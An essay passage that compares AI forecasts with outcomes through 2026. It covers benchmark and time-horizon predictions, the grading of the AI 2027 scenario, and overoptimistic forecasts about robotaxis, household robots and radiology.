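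In October 2026, Todd, a member of the panel, published the fullest comparison of its forecasts with events. He found that forecasts about the use and sale of AI had also been too pessimistic. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

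The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested how well AI can forecast, using a benchmark called ForecastBench. In October 2025 the best model in its sample had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend linearly and projected equal scores in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters, meaning that the difference was too small to detect statistically. That is a looser standard than equal scores, but the projection was still only a few months off, much closer than the panel's experts had come on mathematics or programming.

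### Forecasters who graded themselves

Unlike a panel's median, an individual's forecast can come with the forecaster's reasons. Individuals also choose which of their forecasts to revisit and how strictly to judge them. Brundage asked outside experts to help him judge his forecasts for 2017, and resolved some doubtful cases in his own favour and others against himself.

Brundage calculated his Brier score as 0.22, slightly better than always answering 50%. All four of his false forecasts overestimated progress, but he was only slightly overconfident, since his probabilities add up to about 7.75 correct forecasts out of 11 and seven were correct. He did best when he could extrapolate a trend, as when he forecast that the best system's median score on a set of Atari games would be 300% to 500% of a human tester's. It was 434%, though the system used far more computing power than earlier ones.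 His worst forecasts relied on other researchers' enthusiasm. He gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved, largely because one expert had been optimistic, and a 70% chance of an impressive advance in transfer learning, the reuse of skills from one task in another, because many researchers were excited about the subject.

In 2021, before his work on AI 2027, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story drafted over a weekend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked its claims and found that most of the technical ones had held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to begin writing notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then to become agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which Nardo counts as correct. But he was wrong about how AI would affect politics and culture, predicting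 a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological zones, and chatbots that changed people's political views. He now says he was probably just wrong about persuasion.

People remember this story partly because so much of it came true, and there may have been dozens of similar ones in 2021 that nobody has reread. It also contained no probabilities, so one cannot score it. Even so, its errors went in the same direction as the AI Digest respondents' error about public concern. In both cases, forecasters who knew the technology well expected it to affect society sooner than it did.

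In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and came third in the AI Digest survey, published forecasts for 2026. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% success. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but recent progress looked faster, so her median forecast was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

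In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She said the Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the longest tasks in METR's collection.

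Her retraction may have been premature. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is close to her original median and far below 100 hours. The new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind, and a model might do better on the old type, so these results don't settle either forecast. On the current figures, though, her January forecast was only slightly too low, and her March forecast looks too high.

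Cotra also described ten tasks, five she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five she gave about a 20% chance. In August she graded them in Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models.

| Subject | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
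| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Game design | A two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably met | A ten-hour text game as good as one she admires | Not met |
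| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Met in spirit |

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities add up to an expected total of five tasks completed by the end of December. By mid-August AI had clearly completed two and arguably two more, and it was close to completing the short film. If it completes the film and no others, the total will be five, as she forecast. She was clearly too pessimistic about mathematics, but she may have been too optimistic about the birthday party. She thought AI could already do each part of that task, but she could find no example of it doing the whole task.

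Two of the five forecasts that Todd made as a panellist and later graded were too low. He calls his forecasts rushed. One of the two was for FrontierMath, where in August 2025 he expected scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. Half a year earlier, the AI Digest respondents had expected 40% by the end of 2025. He also forecast 23% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by the end of 2026, and AI exceeded that a year early. The other three results were within his ranges or on course to be. In October he thought his time-horizon forecast of six hours looked about right and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies looked too high.

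### The grading of AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Many of its claims had a number and a date, so its authors could check whether events were keeping pace with the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored how fast each measured quantity moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published, and the scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the rise took about six months instead of two or three, a pace of roughly 0.4.

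Averaging over the different kinds of prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo got about 65%. A pace is the inverse of the ratio of actual to forecast wait, so this corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5, an error of optimism. The parts varied a great deal:

- The story had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
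- Time horizons at 80% success kept pace with the authors' model of the story (1.04), but reached only 0.66 of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The total also depends on the weighting. When Lifland and Kokotajlo counted every prediction equally instead of averaging by kind, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. They considered this a worse measure, but the difference leaves some doubt about the 65% figure.

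By July 2026 they had enough new data to revise the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which corresponds to ratios between about 1.1 and 1.4. Progress may have caught up somewhat, but they had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the scenario's clearest misses, so removing that prediction probably raised the average.

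The story's technical claims did better than its political ones, as in 2021. Its authors correctly predicted that personal assistants would be unreliable and coding agents much more useful. They also put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, and the gap in August was about seven months. But they expected China to have merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and it had not. They call their forecast of AI's prominence in public opinion their largest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

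These grades compare events with the story, not with what its authors believed. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for AGI. Their medians were later because they thought a long delay was more likely than an early arrival. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace a company's best programmers was 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs expects events to run slower than the story, so a pace of 75% could be faster than the authors expected.

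In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues found that they had recently been too pessimistic (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. The estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But if it is nearly right, AI's speed-up of research went from well behind the story in August to ahead of it by the autumn, so either AI research accelerated sharply or the August figure was badly wrong.

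### Which groups came closest

Some of the same questions went to several groups, which makes the differences between them easier to see.

| Question | Public | Superforecasters on the panel | Experts on the panel | Todd | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 50% | – | 75% | 97% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | – | – | 14% | 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
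| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May |

The public expected the least progress, and Todd, who had spent years writing about AI, expected the most. On every question with a clear answer, the higher forecast was closer. Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about progress, with experts between them and the AI company leaders, who mostly overestimated it. The type of expertise mattered little. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce.

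Of these forecasters, the AI Digest respondents seem the most likely to have stopped underestimating progress on benchmarks. They underestimated two scores, overestimated one and forecast two almost exactly, and their ranges were about the right width. A one-year deadline makes forecasting easier, but it can't fully explain their accuracy, because the panel's experts were also forecasting about a year ahead when they expected 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The tests were different, however, and five scores from one year are a small sample. The AI Digest respondents also couldn't have prepared for a jump like o3's, and those who answered before it underestimated progress on FrontierMath about as much as everyone else.

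People who follow AI closely underestimated it again in 2026, at least in mathematics and in how much it would speed up research. Their errors were smaller than those of 2021 and 2022 on most questions, and they noticed them within months. Even respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 remained pessimistic about revenue.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate on average, but chance could easily explain the difference. The AI Futures Project's staff did well overall, with Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413, but they did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress. Someone can also expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think HLMI is decades away, if they doubt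 that benchmark scores measure what a machine needs to replace people.

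## Forecasts that ran too early: robotaxis, robots, radiology and company leaders

The forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores were predicting what software would do on a computer. Forecasts about driverless cars and household robots mostly overestimated progress. From 2015, carmakers and technology companies promised cars that would need no driver by about 2020. A driverless taxi service did open to the public in 2020, but it covered only part of one American metropolitan area, and most of the promises were much more ambitious.

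### Driverless cars promised for 2017 to 2022

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said his eldest son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy never got one. That December Elon Musk expected Tesla's cars to drive themselves completely in about two years. In August 2016 Ford said it would have large numbers of driverless cars working as taxis in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, wrote that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025.

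Companies kept making promises after the first dates had slipped. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019. In March 2018 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, announced plans for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars in the first two years of production, roughly 2020 to 2022, and said they could provide a million trips a day. In April 2019 Musk said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

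At the end of 2017, Tesla's cars still needed a driver's constant attention, and Waymo had just begun testing cars with nobody at the wheel in a suburb of Phoenix. GM postponed the launch it had planned for 2019, and its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022. Ford closed its driverless car venture that October. GM suspended Cruise in 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and shut it down in December 2024. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

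The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives made by 2017. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that the dates for 18 of them had passed and that none of those 18 had come true, even late. Brooks chose the predictions himself and defines "driverless" strictly, but a less strict judge would still find few successes among the promises above.

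### One city or everywhere

The size of the error depends on how one reads the forecast. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. If a working service in one place is enough, several of the forecasts were nearly right, although usually a different company fulfilled them. The table compares that reading with the full promise, measured to December 2026.

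| Forecast | Date given | Ratio if one city is enough | Ratio for the full promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015: his son will need no licence | Autumn 2019 | 1.2 | Above 2.6 |
| Ford, 2016: its own driverless taxis in large numbers | End of 2021 | 0.8 | Above 1.9 |
| Lyft, 2016: most of its rides driverless | September 2021 | Not applicable | Above 2 |
| Waymo, 2018: cars for a million trips a day | About the end of 2022 | Not applicable | Above 1.8 |
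| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | 0.9 | Above 4.5 |

Lyft and Waymo predicted large-scale service, so operating in a single city cannot fulfil their forecasts. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024, about 16 million a week. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo provided more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. Even if all of those rides counted as Lyft's, they would make up about 3% of Lyft's total.

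Half a million rides a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day that Waymo spoke of in 2018. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and the article extended that trend to a million a week by early 2026. Growth then slowed, and weekly rides roughly doubled in the next 19 months. If they keep doubling every 19 months, Waymo will reach a million rides a day around the end of 2032, and the ratio for its 2018 forecast will be about 3.

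### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo operates in 13 areas of the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), though another report lists 15. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000.

Waymo currently gives no freeway rides. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways after several drove into active construction zones and one tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every state, for the second time that year.

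The cars nevertheless crash less often than people do. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, but an independent study found a similar reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries.

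To make the two sets of crashes comparable, the institute kept only the 22% of reported crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported, because driverless car companies also report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police. This left 64 crashes for Waymo's cars in driverless operation. Waymo's advantage over human drivers ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher than theirs, but it had driven little there.

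Neither comparison measures how much help the cars need. Waymo employs people who can look through a car's cameras and tell it what to do, and it pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. Brooks thinks a car requests remote advice every few miles, but he gives no data, and the companies publish none. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. But so many cars sent staff requests for confirmation that replies came late and stationary cars blocked the streets.

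### Folding laundry and driving trucks

Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016, who were not selling robotaxis, were also too optimistic about robots, although their forecasts as a whole showed no clear bias. Grace and colleagues asked them when a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee. The combined median forecast was 5.6 years, or early 2022.

Robots can now fold clothes in demonstrations. In October 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed one that emptied a dryer and folded the clothes, but much more slowly than a shop employee would. ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts robots' success rate at about 12% on real household tasks such as folding laundry and washing dishes. That figure covers many tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about folding. If no robot has yet matched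 the shop employee, the ratio is about 1.9 and rising.

The researchers also gave a median forecast of 8.4 years, or late 2024, for a robot with ordinary hardware to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions. Brooks's account of robot hands makes it unlikely that any robot could do this by then. He reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, but hands with fingers have improved very slowly.

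The forecast for truck driving is harder to judge. The researchers expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027. (An appendix to the survey paper lists 31 to 46 years for truck drivers and 10 to 20 for surgeons, but its rows are almost certainly mislabelled, because the paper's summary gives 2053 for surgeons.) In May 2025 the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

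A long, well-mapped highway between two depots is the easiest part of a truck driver's work, but the survey's definition required machines that could do the whole job better and more cheaply. IIHS noted in July 2026 that no vehicle could yet drive itself in all conditions. The forecast is open until the end of 2027. It will probably prove too optimistic if it covers all trucking, but could still prove right if a few routes are enough.

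### Hinton on radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said at a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals ignored the advice. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and many still could not fill their vacancies.

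These numbers show that the advice was bad, but they don't directly test the forecast. Hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software read images better than people did, since radiologists also choose which scans to make, carry out biopsies and discuss results with other doctors. The software's abilities are a better test. By November 2021, programs had matched radiologists at spotting some individual conditions, but none could read the full range of scans, so the five-year forecast was too optimistic. The ten-year limit passed only last month, and staffing figures can't show whether AI met it.

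Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. This explanation is fair for the technical forecast, but it does not justify the advice to stop training radiologists. Someone who began specialist training in 2016 would have qualified in the early 2020s and could expect to work for decades, so the advice would have been justified only if AI were soon to replace most of the job.

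### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has reviewed his predictions every January since he published them on 1 January 2018. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time, but he now says he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, and it stays correct if the event never happens. The scorecard is therefore a poor measure of how well he can name a date. It still separates him from the executives, because their dates were earlier than his and nearly all of his limits have held. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would deliver parcels from a van to inside people's front doors, and none would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. According to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared both predictions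 safe in the summer of 2026 because nobody had convincingly demonstrated either ability.

Brooks also ruled out driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo had promised to expand from five cities to ten in 2026, and he thought it could not then grow fivefold in a year. Waymo has exceeded that target, but to reach 50 it would still have to more than triple the number of areas it serves during 2027.

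Brooks's forecast for driverless taxis is the clearest case where he may have been too pessimistic. He expected that no service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked within part of a major city before 2032. By the start of 2025, he admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this. It had arrived within at most seven years of his forecast, half the shortest wait he had allowed. Brooks does not count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and they don't always stop where he asks. His objection about staff has some merit, since the companies had promised cars that needed no help. But his forecast described what a passenger could do, and by that standard it was much too pessimistic.

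He is also generous to himself about language models. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing, even though his own account of how they work shows that they are a form of deep learning. He admits he had no idea language models would be the breakthrough.

Brooks gives himself lower marks for other predictions. He expected a laboratory demonstration of parcel delivery to the door from 2025 onwards, but there has been none. He also expected products by 2025 that could hold a conversation with long-term memory and without falling into obvious patterns. He calls this prediction too optimistic because language models do not retain anything outside their current text. By then, however, some chatbots could save notes about a user between conversations, so another judge might call the prediction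 roughly right.

Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete for attention with humanoid ones. But he has built humanoid robots since 1992, and he supports his doubts with specific failings, such as batteries that last minutes and robots that cannot get up after a fall. He mentions one chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030, a forecast that is still unresolved.

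### Company leaders on software

Executives have been much closer when predicting software. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), an anonymous review of such claims, lists this forecast among those whose deadlines have passed. It was too early for the industry, since Google put its own share at well over 30% that April. In October Amodei said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic. If so, the ratio for that one company is about 1.2, but the claim is Anthropic's own and depends on how it counts code that people edit.

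In May 2024, when asked how long it would be until AGI, Musk answered "next year". For anyone who thinks AGI has still not arrived, the ratio is above 1.6, even if the forecast allowed until the last day of 2025.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has a mixed record. In January 2025 he wrote that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents began doing useful programming, but by the end of the year AI was assisting with only about 6% of work tasks, too few to expect a material change across companies. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations fulfilled that forecast on time. He also wrote that robots might do tasks in the real world in 2027, a forecast that is still unresolved.

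Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, which would have worked well over the 18 months to October 2026. This corresponds to a ratio between 1 and 3, and the *AI 2027* scenario, at 1.1 to 1.4, falls within that range. The rule is Todd's impression of recent forecasts, not a count of them. It also fails for cars, because tripling the wait in Musk's 2019 forecast would still have put a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by mid-2024.

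### Why the physical forecasts were too optimistic

One explanation for the slow progress of robot hands is a lack of data. Language models could learn from an enormous stock of existing text, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel when they grip things. Brooks also argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because video leaves out forces and touch. A lack of data explains less about cars. Tesla's customers have supplied it with records of far more driving than Waymo has done, yet Brooks judged Tesla's taxi service to be three or four years behind Waymo's.

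Rare dangerous situations explain more. A program that fails six mathematics problems in ten can still set a record, and its wrong answers injure nobody. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars with the same death rate would have a chance of about e to the power −1.2*m* of driving *m* hundred million miles without a death, which falls to 5% when *m* is 2.5. The fleet would therefore need to drive 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was safer than people, and Waymo took until 2026 to drive that far without drivers. A successful demonstration in 2015 or 2016 provided almost no evidence about risks this rare.

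Waymo's recent troubles were also of this kind, involving construction zones, police roadblocks and dead traffic lights. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's cars were at fault, they had almost always been too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A company can make its cars safer by having them stop or ask for help when unsure, but then it has to pay the helpers, and the stopped cars obstruct traffic.

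Regulation has had less effect than the California order suggests. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Arizona and Texas had welcomed driverless cars for years before Waymo opened to the public there. In radiology, American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products by 2025, so a lack of approvals cannot explain why radiologists kept their jobs. Liability rules for missed tumours may have contributed.

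Many of the forecasters also confused a capability with its widespread use. Brooks distinguishes how fast research advances, how fast companies deploy a technology and how fast it changes the economy. Zimmer's forecast for Lyft could come true only if all three were fast, because even a perfect driverless car in 2018 would have left Lyft just three years to find hundreds of thousands of them. But adoption is sometimes faster than people expect. Todd points out that *AI 2027*, which most readers thought extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Customers can start using a new language model on the day of its release, whereas Waymo has to build cars, map the city and hire people to clean and recharge the cars.

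Commercial interest must have influenced the executives, who were raising money and competing for engineers. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers surveyed in 2016 also predicted laundry folding too early, even though they answered confidentially and had nothing to gain from an early date.

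## Why so many benchmark forecasts were too low

Benchmarks have few of the obstacles that delayed driverless cars, yet forecasters still underestimated the scores. MATH is a good test of the explanations because the Hypermind crowd forecast scores for four successive years and Steinhardt later estimated what had produced the points above its forecasts.

### The shape of score curves

Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve over time. They rise slowly while systems can answer only the easiest questions, quickly once most questions come within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. Someone who extends a straight line through the early scores will therefore underestimate later ones.

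The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has 2.2. If the log-odds rise in a straight line over time, the percentage score follows an S-curve.

| MATH | Score | Log-odds | Rise since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record when the contest opened, August 2021 | 6.9% | −2.60 | – |
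| Crowd forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| Crowd forecast for June 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 0.60 |
| Crowd forecast for June 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | 0.52 |
| Crowd forecast for June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | 0.88 |

The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, which has log-odds of 0.01. The log-odds had risen by 2.61, while the crowd had expected a rise of 0.67 over the same period.

The crowd predicted increasingly large gains, from about 6 percentage points in the first step to 21 in the last, which is a fairly steady climb in log-odds. The predicted curve had roughly the right shape but rose only a quarter as fast as it should have.

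Repeating the crowd's first predicted step in percentage points, a forecaster would have needed seven and a half steps to reach 50.3%. Repeating it in log-odds would have taken just under four. The score actually got there in one step, so even a forecaster with the right curve would have expected a wait almost four times too long.

Todd made the mistake of extrapolating in a straight line. He says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. This is roughly right in log-odds, where the first two rises are 0.71 and 0.81 and the third is only 0.20.

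Knowing about S-curves can also make a forecast too high. The median AI Digest respondent predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 would be 88%, and it was 80.9%. o3 had already scored 71.7%, and some respondents predicted about 90%, arguing that scores climb fast on the steep part of the curve. But an S-curve is steepest in the middle and already flattening at 72%. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, and the models it had run solved only 87% of the questions between them, so reaching 88% required one model to do better than all of those models combined.

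### Methods that earlier scores did not reflect

A trend reflects only the methods people have already tried. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models did worse on MATH when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered immediately. That early evidence proved misleading, because a year later writing out the steps was one of the main reasons for Minerva's record score on MATH.

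Steinhardt listed the other reasons in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Google had trained Minerva on more mathematical text and kept the formulas that earlier collections of web pages had often filtered out. Having Minerva answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer added almost 17 points, because wrong answers vary more than right ones. Without this vote Minerva would have scored about 33%, so the vote raised the log-odds by about 0.7, as much as the crowd had expected from all improvements combined. Making the model almost nine times larger added only 7 points.

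Forecasters could have foreseen some of the progress on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported that a small model with extra mathematical training could match one 130 times its size, so better data was an obvious thing to try. They were also largely right that MATH needed new methods, but that was not a reason to expect a long wait, especially on a test that was five months old when the forecasts began. Steinhardt's research group found that many other benchmarks had a huge early jump followed by slower progress. That history would have justified a much higher probability of a 50% score in June 2022, though not a median forecast that high.

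Training methods changed again in 2024, when companies began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. A model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led it to correct answers. To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to the early data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

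The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, and the training depends on such checks. The acceleration also only loosely matches the arrival of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, growth in its overall index of model ability rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Longer thinking time and heavier reinforcement learning arrived over the same few months, so nobody has cleanly separated their effects. The acceleration also can't explain the forecasting errors of 2021 and 2022, which came before it.

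### Computing power and spending

Forecasters also expected companies to spend much less than they did. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out in Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that both groups in the 2022 tournament thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4 had probably already cost around $60 million, so the forecasts implied that the record would at most triple in about eight years. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's full report added that the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their figures after discussion. The discussion seems to have made the experts' forecast on this question worse.

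Spending does not explain every error. In the Metaculus tournament, the crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated progress in computing power. Prieto traced the largest of the computing errors to a temporary rise in graphics processor prices, which he blamed on pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The two findings are compatible because a forecaster can expect chips to be cheaper than they turn out to be and still underestimate how many chips companies will buy.

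The effect of spending also depended on the benchmark. Size added only 7 points to Minerva's score, so a perfect forecast of Google's budget would not have helped much on MATH in 2022. But for the following year, Steinhardt guessed in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that about 11 of the 18 points gained on MATH came from a larger model with more and better-proportioned training. He attributed another 8 to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and subtracted one because it had less mathematical data than Minerva. He credited GPT-4's rise on MMLU mainly to scale, so forecasts of computing power were more useful there than for the first jump on MATH.

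### Treating a speed-up as temporary

By early 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from a slow trend that had lasted for years or a faster one that had begun in 2024. Todd says he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. Progress then stayed on the faster trend, and he thinks he should also have given more weight to further acceleration.

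Many analysts had a serious argument for expecting a slowdown. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, recorded in January 2026, more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Companies could not keep multiplying thinking time at that rate because chip factories could not supply the extra processors fast enough, so these analysts concluded that the gains were mostly a one-off.

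Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how much depends on which years one uses. The longest time horizon was about five hours when she made it, and she later worked out what each trend would have implied for the end of the year:

| Trend | Time to double | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Her rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
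| 2025 alone | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. She explains that she took the faster trend seriously but calculated in her head using "two doublings a year", then added a little. She had hardly considered the 2025 figures. She also measured growth from five hours in January, although the model that achieved five hours had come out in late November, so she left out another month of growth. She concluded that the previous year's trend would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven years.

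That lesson may be too strong. METR's November figure of 27 hours, though measured on different tasks, is much closer to her median than to 43 or 54. Steinhardt also forecast well in 2022 by assuming that the speed-up on MATH would partly fade.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a more general tendency to expect slow progress. In 2009 he told Yudkowsky that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. He thought he was expressing extreme uncertainty, since he knew of no trend that led to human-level AI by a particular date. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he concluded that he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, which in practice turned his uncertainty into a forecast that little would change.

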